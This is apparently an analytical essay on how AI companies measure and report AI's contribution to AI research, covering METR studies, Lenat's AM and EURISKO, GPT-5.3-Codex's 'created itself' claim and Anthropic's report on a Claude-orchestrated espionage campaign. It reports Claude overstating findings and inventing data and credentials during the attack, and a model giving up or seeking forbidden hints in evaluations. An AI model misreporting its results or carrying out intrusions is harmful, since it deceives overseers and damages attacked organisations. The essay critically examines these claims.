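Research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that puts the speed of research at roughly (uplift)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45. With compute held fixed, an uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times faster, and doubling the speed takes an uplift of about 3.5. The staff's estimate of 4 would imply a factor of 2.1. But in its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the acceleration due to AI as "well short of" a doubling. Either the staff estimate was too high, as Anthropic partly admits, or the formula omits something.

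### Feeling faster

METR's early-2025 trial is the best-known evidence that people misjudge their own uplift. METR gave open-source developers real tasks and randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed it had sped them up by about 20%, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5. If Anthropic's researchers overestimated by as much, their estimate of 4 would fall to about 2.8, the same as Kwa's first calculation. That may be a coincidence. Part of the developers' error came from inexperience with AI tools, which is not a problem at Anthropic.

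The slowdown finding is now out of date. Even at the time, METR described it as a snapshot of early-2025 tools in one setting. When METR (2026) ran a second study, the design had started to break down. Developers expected so much more from AI that they left out some of the tasks it would have helped with most, and METR was probably missing the keenest users too. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have contributed to these problems. METR concluded that its new estimate was likely a lower bound on AI's benefit. As the tools improve, fewer people will agree to work without them, so it gets harder to repeat the trial that exposed the gap between perceived and actual speed.

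The remaining evidence comes from surveys. In May, METR (2026) published a survey of how AI had changed people's work. The median answers were that AI had made respondents 3 times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR had expected this gap, because people can do low-value work very fast. Looking back to March 2025, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. METR's trial had measured a slowdown in that period, though among a different group of developers.

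By October 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting figures well above those. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes informal polls on the company's Slack, in which people voted with emoji reactions and said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The figure is also for speed, and if speed overstates value as much at Anthropic as in METR's survey, a 12-fold gain in speed would mean a gain in value of between 5.6 and 8 times.

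### How fast the models improve

Acceleration, which is different from uplift, is how many times faster a company's models improve than they did in an earlier period. METR tried to measure it at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with far better access than outsiders usually get, though much of its evidence remains redacted. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3.

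The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis, the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the distribution of question difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

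*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make them a poor comparison. The public data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. So it is fairly clear that Anthropic's progress has sped up, but much less clear that its pace has doubled.

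METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively judged that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. One researcher at the company said hiring was probably the biggest cause. If METR's central figures are right, AI's contribution alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast as before.

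Chan and Huamani (2026) report the finding in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. They compare the current pace with "a year ago", although METR's baseline is a 19-month period that ended in October 2025.

The staff felt 12 times faster while the models improved 2 times faster. These numbers measure different things, so the gap doesn't show that the staff were wrong by a factor of six. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the numbers may even be consistent. Cotra took no part in METR's assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

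Models improve through bigger training runs and better algorithms. If training runs grow only at their old pace, the whole speed-up has to come from better algorithms. Suppose algorithms accounted for a share s of past progress. To double the overall pace, they have to improve 1 + 1/s times as fast, which is 3 times if s is a half and 2.5 times if s is two thirds. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because AI may not be responsible for all of the acceleration.

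Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, which gives an uplift of 4 to 9. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for today is an uplift of 10, with a wide margin of error.

The same reasoning resolves the puzzle about the Mythos Preview system card. An uplift of 4 would double the rate at which algorithms improve, but if training runs kept growing as before, the models would improve only 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. Greenblatt's formula covers the speed of research but not the growth of training runs, so the staff's 4 and the company's "well short of" 2 could both have been about right.

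However, Cotra's figure of 10 is not an independent check on the staff's 12, because it starts from METR's 2 and depends heavily on the weight given to labour. If that weight is 0.7 instead of 0.5, improving algorithms 3 times as fast takes an uplift of about 5. If it is 0.4, it takes about 16. Cotra's argument is enough to show that 12 isn't absurd, but not that it's right.

Sceptics have also underestimated the speed-up from AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt, a leading researcher at Redwood, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Redwood had good reason to correct Amodei's claim about the share of code, but by October 2026 the measured acceleration was well above Greenblatt's forecast.

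### Research without a fixed answer

Most of the evidence for METR's 2 comes from benchmarks with checkable answers. Recursive self-improvement would also need AI to choose what to work on and judge whether a result means anything, and the evidence on whether it can do so is thinner and more mixed.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* tests this directly through "shadow evaluations," in which an agent gets the central question of a good unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the result. The study used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and the frontier agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. Two papers make a very small sample, and graders who have already answered a question may undervalue a different approach.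 Still, a company with this result could truthfully announce that its agent had completed all the engineering for a NeurIPS project, and most readers would take that to mean the agent had done the research.

Anthropic's best result looks very different. In an experiment that it published in April 2026, teams of Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of a gap they closed:

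gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap between them in a week. The agents recovered 97%, using about $18,000 of compute and 800 cumulative hours of work. That is roughly ten times the 80 or so hours two people would work in a week, although the agents worked in parallel. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Because the agents had a score to improve, this was much closer to a well-specified task than the NeurIPS questions were.

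Anthropic has also tested models' judgment on individual decisions. It picked 129 moments at which one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken a wrong turn, showed models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the suggestions with what the person had done. Mythos Preview's suggestions were judged better 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. According to a footnote, the models did better only about 20% of the time on 127 moments at which the person had made a strong choice. If every decision belonged to one of these two groups, a model would beat the person more often than not only if more than about two thirds of the person's choices were poor. Anthropic offers the test as a way of tracking models over time, and the rise from 51% to 64% is evidence of improvement,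 but the 64% is not evidence that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers.

This is difficult partly because experts don't agree on what good judgment is. For its TASTE benchmark, Anthropic asked experienced safety researchers to compare research proposals in pairs. It estimates that researchers agree with the resulting 92 labels 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model in the published comparison, Fable 5, reached 60%.

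Claude's record on Anthropic's own engineering problems is better. Anthropic reports that in May 2026 Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, up from 26% six months earlier. In one case, a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the cluster. In about two hours, Claude found the debugging flag that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix, which would normally have taken two to three days. One weakness of the 76% figure is that another copy of Claude decides whether a session succeeded. A session counts as a success if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections, so the rate doesn't measure whether the job was worth doing.

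These problems had a set goal and an open-ended method. The engineer wanted the training jobs to stop crashing, and in the supervision experiment people had chosen the problem and written the rubric. The NeurIPS agents started from an open research question, and the papers' authors judged the answers. Anthropic makes much the same distinction in the June essay, which says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgment about which goals to choose.

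## How human work drops out of the story

Anthropic was open about what people contributed to its supervision experiment, but other accounts of what AI has done leave human work out. Sometimes a program's author doesn't report all the help the program had. Sometimes a company writes that a model did something when its engineers used the model to do it. A company can also choose a measure by which people contributed very little, such as the number of steps they carried out, and leave out the decisions they made.

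### Lenat's discovery programs

The problem is much older than language models. In 1976 Douglas Lenat, a PhD student at Stanford, finished a program called AM, for "Automated Mathematician". In *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (1977), he reported that AM rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts and theorems in an hour, including the natural numbers, arithmetic and unique factorisation (every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way).

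*Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025), a history of Lenat's career, explains how AM worked. Lenat gave it 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try next. AM kept a scored list of possible tasks and took the highest-scoring one. The heuristics that fitted that task then created new concepts and added tasks to the list.

*Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) retraces some of AM's discoveries. One heuristic was to make a new concept from the overlap when some but not all examples of one concept are also examples of another. AM found that some factorisations of numbers are pairs, made them a concept, looked at which numbers factorise that way, and arrived at the primes. Another heuristic was to try familiar operations on an interesting new set. AM added primes together, found that the sums were the even numbers, and so proposed Goldbach's conjecture, that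 every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

Lenat's part in this was larger than the summary suggests. AM had no information about which of its concepts were already well known. According to Liu, Lenat regularly interrupted the program to check its results, and gave any concept he recognised its usual name. The step from sets to numbers depended on this. Lenat had supplied a test for whether two lists were equal, and AM loosened it into a test for whether they had the same length. A heuristic then built a function that replaced every item in a list with the same symbol, so that any two lists of the same length came out identical. Lenat called these lists "Numbers". Haase argues that Lenat made the link between a row of identical symbols and the idea of a number when he named it. Haase concedes that this objection could be merely philosophical, but it had a practical side, since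 the heuristic could do nothing further with such featureless lists and AM used it only once.

Lenat had not published the code, so other researchers had to rely on his thesis. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) examined it in *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* and found the techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". According to Liu, they argued that the control structure was probably more complicated than "do the highest-scoring task next", and that vague English descriptions hid the details of important rules. Liu's example is a rule that a certain kind of conjecture is interesting if it is "frequently used", with no indication of how often that is.

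These details affect how much of the credit belongs to AM and how much to Lenat. AM did something remarkable if a simple loop and some general rules of thumb were enough to reach prime numbers, but much of the discovery was Lenat's if the results depended on unpublished code that he had adjusted until familiar mathematics came out.

Lenat and John Seely Brown replied in the same journal with *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, which Liu quotes at length. They attributed the vagueness to condensing long pieces of code into short English phrases. They thought some of the complaints were misreadings, accepted that others were about real inconsistencies in the thesis, and agreed that Lenat should have provided the code.

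Lenat and Brown then made a bigger concession. AM worked by making small changes to short programs in the language Lisp, and mathematical functions are short in Lisp, so a small change to a useful function often produces another useful one. The code for notions such as "similar to" and "not often" also contained a good deal of knowledge about elementary mathematics. They wrote that they hadn't noticed this until they were working on the reply. The original account therefore left out part of the human contribution because its author didn't know it was there, and asking researchers to be honest about their help would not have fixed that.

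The explanation written eight years later was not a test either. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a success because it did interesting and novel things, but also a "methodological failure" because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed. The obvious study would be to remove one part of the program at a time and see which discoveries disappear. Haase was kinder because Lenat kept trying to explain his project, while most AI projects of the period got brief attention and no follow-up at all. Liu reports that AM's code has turned up in the backups of Stanford's AI laboratory, so somebody could still run that study.

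AM eventually ran out of interesting things to do because it couldn't invent new heuristics. Lenat designed its successor, EURISKO, to invent them, making it an early attempt at a program that improves itself. In 1981 EURISKO designed a fleet that won a national tournament of *Traveller*, a science-fiction wargame in which each player has a trillion credits to spend on ships. The organisers changed the rules, and a new EURISKO fleet won again in 1982. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO: A Program That Learns New Heuristics and Domain Concepts*, points out that nobody connected with the program had played the game before the first tournament.

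Lenat was fairly open about the human work this time. The same paper lists 146 concepts that EURISKO needed for the game and that people entered by hand. It also reports that storing the program's control code in a form EURISKO could edit, so that it could improve the way it worked, had "always resulted in bugs". Liu adds that EURISKO ran overnight, and that each morning Lenat deleted heuristics he thought were bad and added others, because the program could otherwise get stuck for a long time. Lenat estimated that he deserved 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, but the legend Liu describes, of an undefeated program, leaves out Lenat's share.

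Stephen Wolfram, the creator of Mathematica, met Lenat in the early 1980s and was dismissive when he heard that AM had discovered theorems. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), he recalls asking, "What did you put in? What did you get out?" For EURISKO, Lenat could have answered at least part of the first question by counting the concepts that people had created, because every concept in the program had a label giving its creator, the date and how it came about. The label on the "energy gun", for example, records that Lenat made it in June 1981 by editing the concept for a nuclear missile.

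### The model that was "instrumental in creating itself"

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing code and operating a computer, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes it as "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". The next sentence says that the Codex team "used early versions to debug its own training", and a later section describes what staff used the model for. But the widely quoted sentence about the model creating itself leaves these people out, because the model is its subject.

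The tasks in that section are as follows.

| Task | People's part, according to the post | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and debugging the training run, tracking patterns in it, proposing fixes | The research team used the model and studied the results | Training |
| Improving the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools | The engineering team used the model | Adapting the product |
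| Finding the causes of bugs | Staff noticed odd behaviour affecting users, then used the model | After people had begun using it |
| Estimating how much work the model got done per turn | A researcher wanted to know, and the model devised and ran the analysis | Early testing |
| Building data pipelines and charts | A data scientist worked with the model | Early testing |
| Adjusting computing clusters to traffic | The post mentions nobody | Launch |

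Only the training work was strictly part of creating the model. Most of the other tasks came after there was a model to test or sell. "Itself" is also imprecise, because early versions of the model helped with later ones. On the five-step scale for autonomy claims suggested earlier, most of these tasks belong on the second or third step, where AI does a job that people set and check. "Creating itself" sounds like the last step, where the AI also chooses the task.

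The phrase is defensible, since something can be instrumental without being in charge, and the model may well have saved OpenAI's engineers a great deal of time. OpenAI says that Codex produced "powerful acceleration" of its teams, but it gives no figure and doesn't explain why this model is the first to fit the description.

OpenAI published better evidence on the same day. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model "does not reach High capability on AI self-improvement", a level OpenAI defines as equivalent to a good mid-career research engineer. OpenAI relied on two tests. In the first, the model has to reproduce the kind of changes that engineers make to a large internal codebase, and hidden tests check the result. In the second, it has to use code and logs to find the causes of 20 real research and engineering problems, each of which had held up a major OpenAI project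 for at least a day. GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on the first test and slightly worse on the second.

On the two tests closest to helping build a model, the first model "instrumental in creating itself" was no better than the one before it. The announcement does report large gains on other tests. Scores rose from 64.0% to 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, and from 38.2% to 64.7% on a test of operating a desktop computer. Those skills would help with debugging and managing deployments, so staff may really have found the new model much more useful. That supports the claim that it helped, which is much weaker than the claim that it created itself.

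The two documents are consistent, because a model can help engineers without being able to replace one. But OpenAI left the self-improvement rating out of the announcement, even though it is the one that bears on the post's most striking claim. The company did report that the model was its first to be rated High in cybersecurity, with the caveat that it lacked definitive evidence of end-to-end attacks.

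The word "autonomously" needs similar care. OpenAI writes in the announcement that the model improved two video games "autonomously over millions of tokens" (a token is a short piece of text), but in the same sentence it mentions follow-up prompts such as "fix the bug" and "improve the game". OpenAI chose these generic prompts in advance, and they kept the model going while giving it very little guidance. In a more telling example from the system card, Irregular, a security company that tested the model before release, found that it sometimes asked for hints or gave up, although its instructions forbade this. Irregular then resumed the session to make it continue. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but the resulting success rates, such as 86% on one set of challenges, don't show how often the model would have finished if nobody had restarted it.

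Some of the press checked the boast instead of repeating it. On the day of the release, Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) noted that there were already headlines reading "Codex built itself" and called them an overstatement. It compared the listed tasks to what other software companies already did with AI. It also said OpenAI had not claimed that the model built itself, which is a little generous, because OpenAI's phrase "instrumental in creating itself" is not far from "built itself", though it is weaker.

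Frank Landymore of Futurism also read past the first sentence and concluded, in *OpenAI's Latest AI Was Created Using "Itself," Company Claims*, that the model had helped human coders with some of their tasks. His headline changes the verb to "created using," which implies that people were using the model. The stronger reading still spread on social media, where the writer of an AI newsletter posted, "Holy moly — so it begins!"

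### Ninety percent of what?

A company can describe the human work accurately and still obscure it with a percentage. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a spying operation in which hackers used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. It said with high confidence that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. The hackers got into a handful of the targets.

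Anthropic's report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes 80 to 90% of "tactical operations" to the AI. People did the strategic work of picking targets, approving each move to a more serious stage and making the final decision about what data to take. The figure excludes this work by definition. Yet the report also gives a second version of the figure, and on the same page it puts the human share at 10 to 20% of "total effort" rather than of tactical operations.

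Most later versions left it out. In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic wrote that the hackers used AI to perform 80 to 90% "of the campaign". Fortune (2025) reported the figure as 80 to 90% of the work in the attack. SecureWorld's *Anthropic: China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Automate Cyber Espionage Campaign* applied it to the "intrusion lifecycle". These versions kept the number but changed what it was a percentage of, and Anthropic itself made the first change. Fortune and SecureWorld did both report that the attack was not fully autonomous.

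The shorter post also includes a very different measure. It says that people had to step in at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". An invented example shows how much the two measures can differ.

Suppose investigators use an AI agent to look for fraud in a company's accounts. The agent opens files, compares payments and writes summaries, taking 900 actions over six hours. The investigators take 100 actions over two hours. They choose the company, pick the department to examine, decide that one odd pattern justifies asking for bank records, judge which findings to believe and decide what to report. The agent makes three choices of similar importance: which accounts to start with, which pattern to follow up and how to rank the results.

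| What to count | AI | People | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Hours | 6 | 2 | 75% |
| Main decisions | 3 | 5 | 38% |

All three percentages describe the same investigation. "AI did 90% of the work" and "people made most of the important decisions" are both true.

Counting actions also rewards inefficiency. If the agent needed 9,000 actions to get the same result, its share would rise to 9,000 of 9,100 actions, or almost 99%. Failed attempts and invented findings would count as work too. Ordinary software also scores very well. A payroll program carries out nearly all its actions without a person, but people don't consider it an autonomous accountant.

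Decisions are a better guide to who was in charge, but they are harder to count because somebody has to judge which choices are important enough to include. If choosing which file to open next counts as a decision, the agent in the example makes hundreds, and its share goes back above 90%. With five human decisions, the AI needs to make only 45 to reach 90%. Anthropic gives the number of human decisions but no comparable number for Claude, so nobody outside the company can calculate Claude's share of the decisions.

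The number of human decisions also depended on how the hackers set up the operation. Claude stopped for approval at certain points because they had arranged for it to. Perhaps it would have made bad choices on its own, or perhaps they just didn't want to hand over control. The four to six decision points are therefore evidence of what Claude did in this operation, but much weaker evidence of what it could have done alone. It might even have needed fewer human decisions than it got.

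### What Anthropic's evidence can support

Anthropic says it worked out the 80 to 90% figure from the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. At the peak, Claude received several requests a second, too fast for a person to type. It also took in far more data than it wrote out, which Anthropic argues means Claude was analysing the stolen data instead of explaining it to a human reader.

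The report gives time estimates for two stages of the operation. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. The operator's share of the time is about 3 to 5% if the shorter times are paired with each other and the longer times with each other, and 14% if the operator's longest time is paired with Claude's shortest. Measured by time, 80 to 90% therefore looks low as an estimate of Claude's share of those stages. But these are stages in which Claude did most of the work, and the estimates don't cover the time people spent choosing targets or building the system that directed Claude.

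That system makes the percentage hard to interpret. According to the report, software that the hackers had built kept track of the attack and moved it from one phase to the next. A fast stream of requests shows that no person was sending them one by one, but not how much of the organising was done by Claude and how much by ordinary code that people had written beforehand. A split between "AI" and "humans" has no category for that code, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it counted it.

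Anthropic also acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude. It has better evidence about requests to Claude than any outside critic could have. But if the hackers spent a week planning, checking results by hand or using the access they had gained, that work would mostly be missing from Anthropic's records. The report mentions signs that the group handed access on to other teams. So "80-90% of the campaign" is a share of a total that Anthropic couldn't observe. A claim about "80 to 90% of the technical steps that passed through Claude" would have been easier to defend.

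Another passage in the report suggests that people did more work than the list of decisions implies. Claude "frequently overstated findings" and sometimes made up data, so the hackers had to check all its claimed results carefully. If people did the checking, it belongs in the human share of the work, and it is hard to fit into 10 minutes a stage. The shorter post plays this problem down, saying that Claude "didn't always work perfectly" and "occasionally" invented credentials, and it omits the need to check every result. Both versions do say that the errors remain an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

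Anthropic corrected the shorter post the day after publishing it. The original had put the speed of the attack at "thousands of requests per second", and the correction reads "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". At three a second, 3,000 requests take about 17 minutes instead of about one second. The full report gives the slower rate, so someone probably introduced the error when writing the summary. Anthropic did not change the 80 to 90% figure, and several requests a second is still too fast for a person. The security-breach website breached.company repeats the original error, listing "Thousands of requests per second" under a heading about the 80 to 90% figure.

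### The critics

Many security professionals were unimpressed by Anthropic's report, mostly because they couldn't check its claims. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explains that good reports on break-ins usually contain "indicators of compromise", the traces that let other organisations find out whether the same group has attacked them, but Anthropic published none. The Stack, a technology news site, collected similar complaints, including one from a security specialist who wrote that "not a whole lot of the information is verifiable". The Stack contrasted the report with one from a month earlier by the security firm Volexity, which included such indicators. Volexity had also concluded that hackers were using language models, but it explained how difficult this is to establish and what had persuaded it, including some nonsensical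 decisions by the attackers.

This is a fair complaint about the report's usefulness, and the omission makes the whole story harder to confirm, but it has less to do with the 80 to 90% figure. Indicators of compromise would help a company recognise the attackers, but they wouldn't show how the attackers divided the work with Claude. To check that, outsiders would need a definition of an "action", a count for each stage and a sample of the logs.

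Other critics thought the figure was too high. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, called the operation "a hybrid model" in which an AI did the technical work and people supervised the critical decisions. She considered this closer to advanced automation than to real autonomy and said existing scripts could have achieved similar efficiencies. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many of the details plausible but thought Anthropic had probably overstated the story.

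Mitrokotsa's description is nearly the same as the one in Anthropic's report, which has the heading "AI-driven autonomous operations with human supervision". The two sides disagree less about what happened than about whether to call it "autonomous". Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, defended Anthropic's emphasis, telling Live Science that the attacks themselves were trivial and that the news was how much of the coordination the AI did.

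Murray was wary of the report for a different reason. AI tools often fail at difficult tasks, and the report described Claude Code performing them more reliably than usual. He suggested that Claude's errors might explain why the hackers succeeded against only a few of the 30 targets. But nobody knows how many the same group would have broken into without AI, so the low success rate is little evidence about Claude's performance. Murray also thought it would be foolish to assume that AI-assisted hacking would stay weak.

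Replying to a US senator about the report, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. A motive to exaggerate is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is wrong. The critics also had a more specific reason for distrust. According to The Stack, Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's security chief, wrote in 2024 that the company's Opus model could find complex vulnerabilities with trivial prompting. A researcher, Sean Heelan, then pointed out that the model appeared to have invented both the flaw in Clinton's example and the fix for it.

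The press mostly reported the doubts along with the 80-90% figure. PC Gamer's headline begins "Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign" and continues "but cybersecurity critics are sceptical".

### What happened afterwards

Later evidence counts against the critics who doubted that AI could manage a long operation. Mitrokotsa had said that linking complex stages without human validation "remains difficult". Less than three months later, OpenAI reported in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that the model had completed 12 of 15 simulated operations from start to finish, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI concluded that it could no longer rule out that the model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

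A scenario counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, so the 80% pass rate is not the success rate for a single attempt. Somebody, or some program, also has to run the repeated attempts and identify which one worked. No defenders were watching the simulated networks and able to interfere. The model solved none of a separate set of multi-stage scenarios from Irregular.

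Malpedia, a public catalogue of malware and threat reports, labels Anthropic's November 2025 report with the code of one group and its September 2026 report on misuse with the codes of 37. Some of the increase may come from better detection or a broader scope, and the codes don't show how much of the work each group left to the AI.

Wilkes's judgment that the 2025 operation was an early demonstration of something bigger looks more convincing now than it did then. But Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90% described events in September 2025, when the hackers were using an older model. More capable models make that figure easier to believe without adding to the evidence Anthropic had when it published it.

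## Why companies overstate, and sometimes understate

OpenAI announced a model that had been "instrumental in creating itself" on the same day that it rated the model below its own threshold for AI self-improvement. An impressive announcement attracts customers, while a higher rating would have brought extra safety requirements. AI companies gain from strong claims in some documents and weak ones in others, so a reader who knows what a document is for can often guess whether its claims might be too strong or too weak. That is a reason to check the claims, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

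### What a strong claim can bring

On 1 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement for an initial public offering. Three days later it published the essay in which it said that Claude wrote more than 80% of its code. In *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that some observers suspected the company of stirring up hype before the offering.

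The timing alone is weak evidence. Anthropic was already valued at $965 billion, and Amodei had been making similar claims since March 2025. US rules also restrict publicity before a share offering, which gave the company's lawyers a reason to tone the essay down.

The public filing in October is better evidence of the incentive. CBS News quoted the company's promise in its headline, *Anthropic files for IPO, touting AI's ability to "improve how humans live"*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the core business plan is "closing the loop", which he equates with recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, investors can also use any figure for how much Claude contributes to its successor to judge how the plan is going.

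Rivals are under the same pressure. Nolan reports that three of the main labs had upcoming share offerings, and that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to go public first. In September 2026 OpenAI announced its automated research intern and Anthropic announced that Claude led 26% of its model research. A company that says nothing in such a month looks behind. But companies whose models reach similar abilities at about the same time would make similar announcements anyway, so the timing doesn't show that either company exaggerated to match the other.

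Even a safety disclosure can work as an advertisement. In August Anthropic revealed that it was using an unreleased "Model 2", which it described as a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) led with the model appearing more powerful than Mythos, the company's best. Outsiders had good reason to want information about Model 2, but customers could not test it.

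The evidence on recruitment is thinner. According to a Fortune headline from the same week as the June essay, Amodei asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down. Companies that compete this hard for staff have a reason to appear ahead of their rivals, since many researchers would like to work wherever the next big advance will happen. The headline doesn't show that anyone has exaggerated a claim to recruit researchers.

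Strong claims can also influence policy. Anthropic used the June essay to call for a pause in AI development, provided that several well-resourced labs in several countries stopped on the same terms. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had previously accused the company of running a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning it wanted rules that would slow its rivals. Anthropic rejects the charge, which resembles LeCun's complaint about the cyber-espionage report. The company does have an incentive to favor strict rules, because a company that already employs many safety researchers would probably cope with them better than a newcomer would. But critics have interests too, since LeCun's employer, Meta, released open models that such rules might have restricted.

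### Promises that oblige other people

These incentives can work without anyone lying. Sociologists of expectations study how statements about a future technology change what people do in the present. One of them, Harro van Lente, described the basic process in 1993. Engineers promise that a technology will be able to do something, and funders and allies who accept the promise give them money and support. The promise then becomes a requirement, because the engineers have to deliver and competitors have to respond in case it comes true without them. Van Lente, Mads Borup and two colleagues surveyed this field in 2006. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) summarises their point that promising a technology brings investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true.

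Anthropic's position in late 2026 fits this description. Mowshowitz estimated that the company had raised $141 billion, had $131 billion in hand and had committed to spending about $800 billion on computing. It can meet those commitments only if its revenue or its investors' money keeps growing very fast, and both depend on people continuing to expect much better models.

Companies also have to act on what they expect their rivals to do. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, Anthropic explains why it no longer promises to meet safety standards regardless of what other developers do. It argues that if one developer paused while the rest went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

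Amodei's forecast in March 2025 that AI would soon write 90% of code may have encouraged his own engineers to hand more of their code to Claude. If it did, the forecast partly caused the later rise in Claude's share, so that rise is a poor measure of how good his evidence was when he made it.

Barkett applied this theory to two essays that Altman and Amodei published within weeks of each other in late 2024. Both men deny being prophets but make prophecies, present powerful AI as the next step in history, concede some risks within an optimistic story, and imply that companies like theirs are indispensable. Barkett accepts that this could be ordinary signalling, in which talk of inevitability supports the share price and talk of humanity keeps regulators friendly. But he thinks it also makes the companies look like the natural people to decide how AI develops, which disclosure rules alone wouldn't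 change. Two essays by rival chief executives aren't enough to establish that, and Barkett didn't study whether readers found them persuasive. His point about conceding risk is still useful, because it explains how a warning can strengthen a promise by implying that the technology is powerful.

Critics can spread a company's claims while attacking the company. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, called this "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay. The critic accepts the company's claims about its product's power and objects only to the consequences. For example, social media companies tell advertisers that they can steer people's behaviour, and critics then warn that the same companies control our minds. Neither group has shown that the steering works very well. Vinsel worries that criti-hype distracts from duller problems that already exist.

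In her Fortune story, Nolan reported doubts about Anthropic's motives and wrote that, by the company's own account, AI had not yet reached the point of improving itself. Her headline nevertheless repeated the warning that AI could "soon build itself without human involvement". A reader who distrusts Anthropic could finish the article more suspicious of the company yet more convinced of its most dramatic claim.

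Vinsel's argument applies only when the critic hasn't checked the claim. Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code by mid-2026, so anyone who dismissed that claim as hype would have been wrong.

### What a weak claim can avoid

The Responsible Scaling Policy gives Anthropic a reason to claim less. It sets a threshold for automated research, which the company would consider crossed in either of two cases. One is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three parts:

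- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would otherwise expect, and at double the fastest rate it has sustained, over at least three generations of models, without much help from AI.
- Automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
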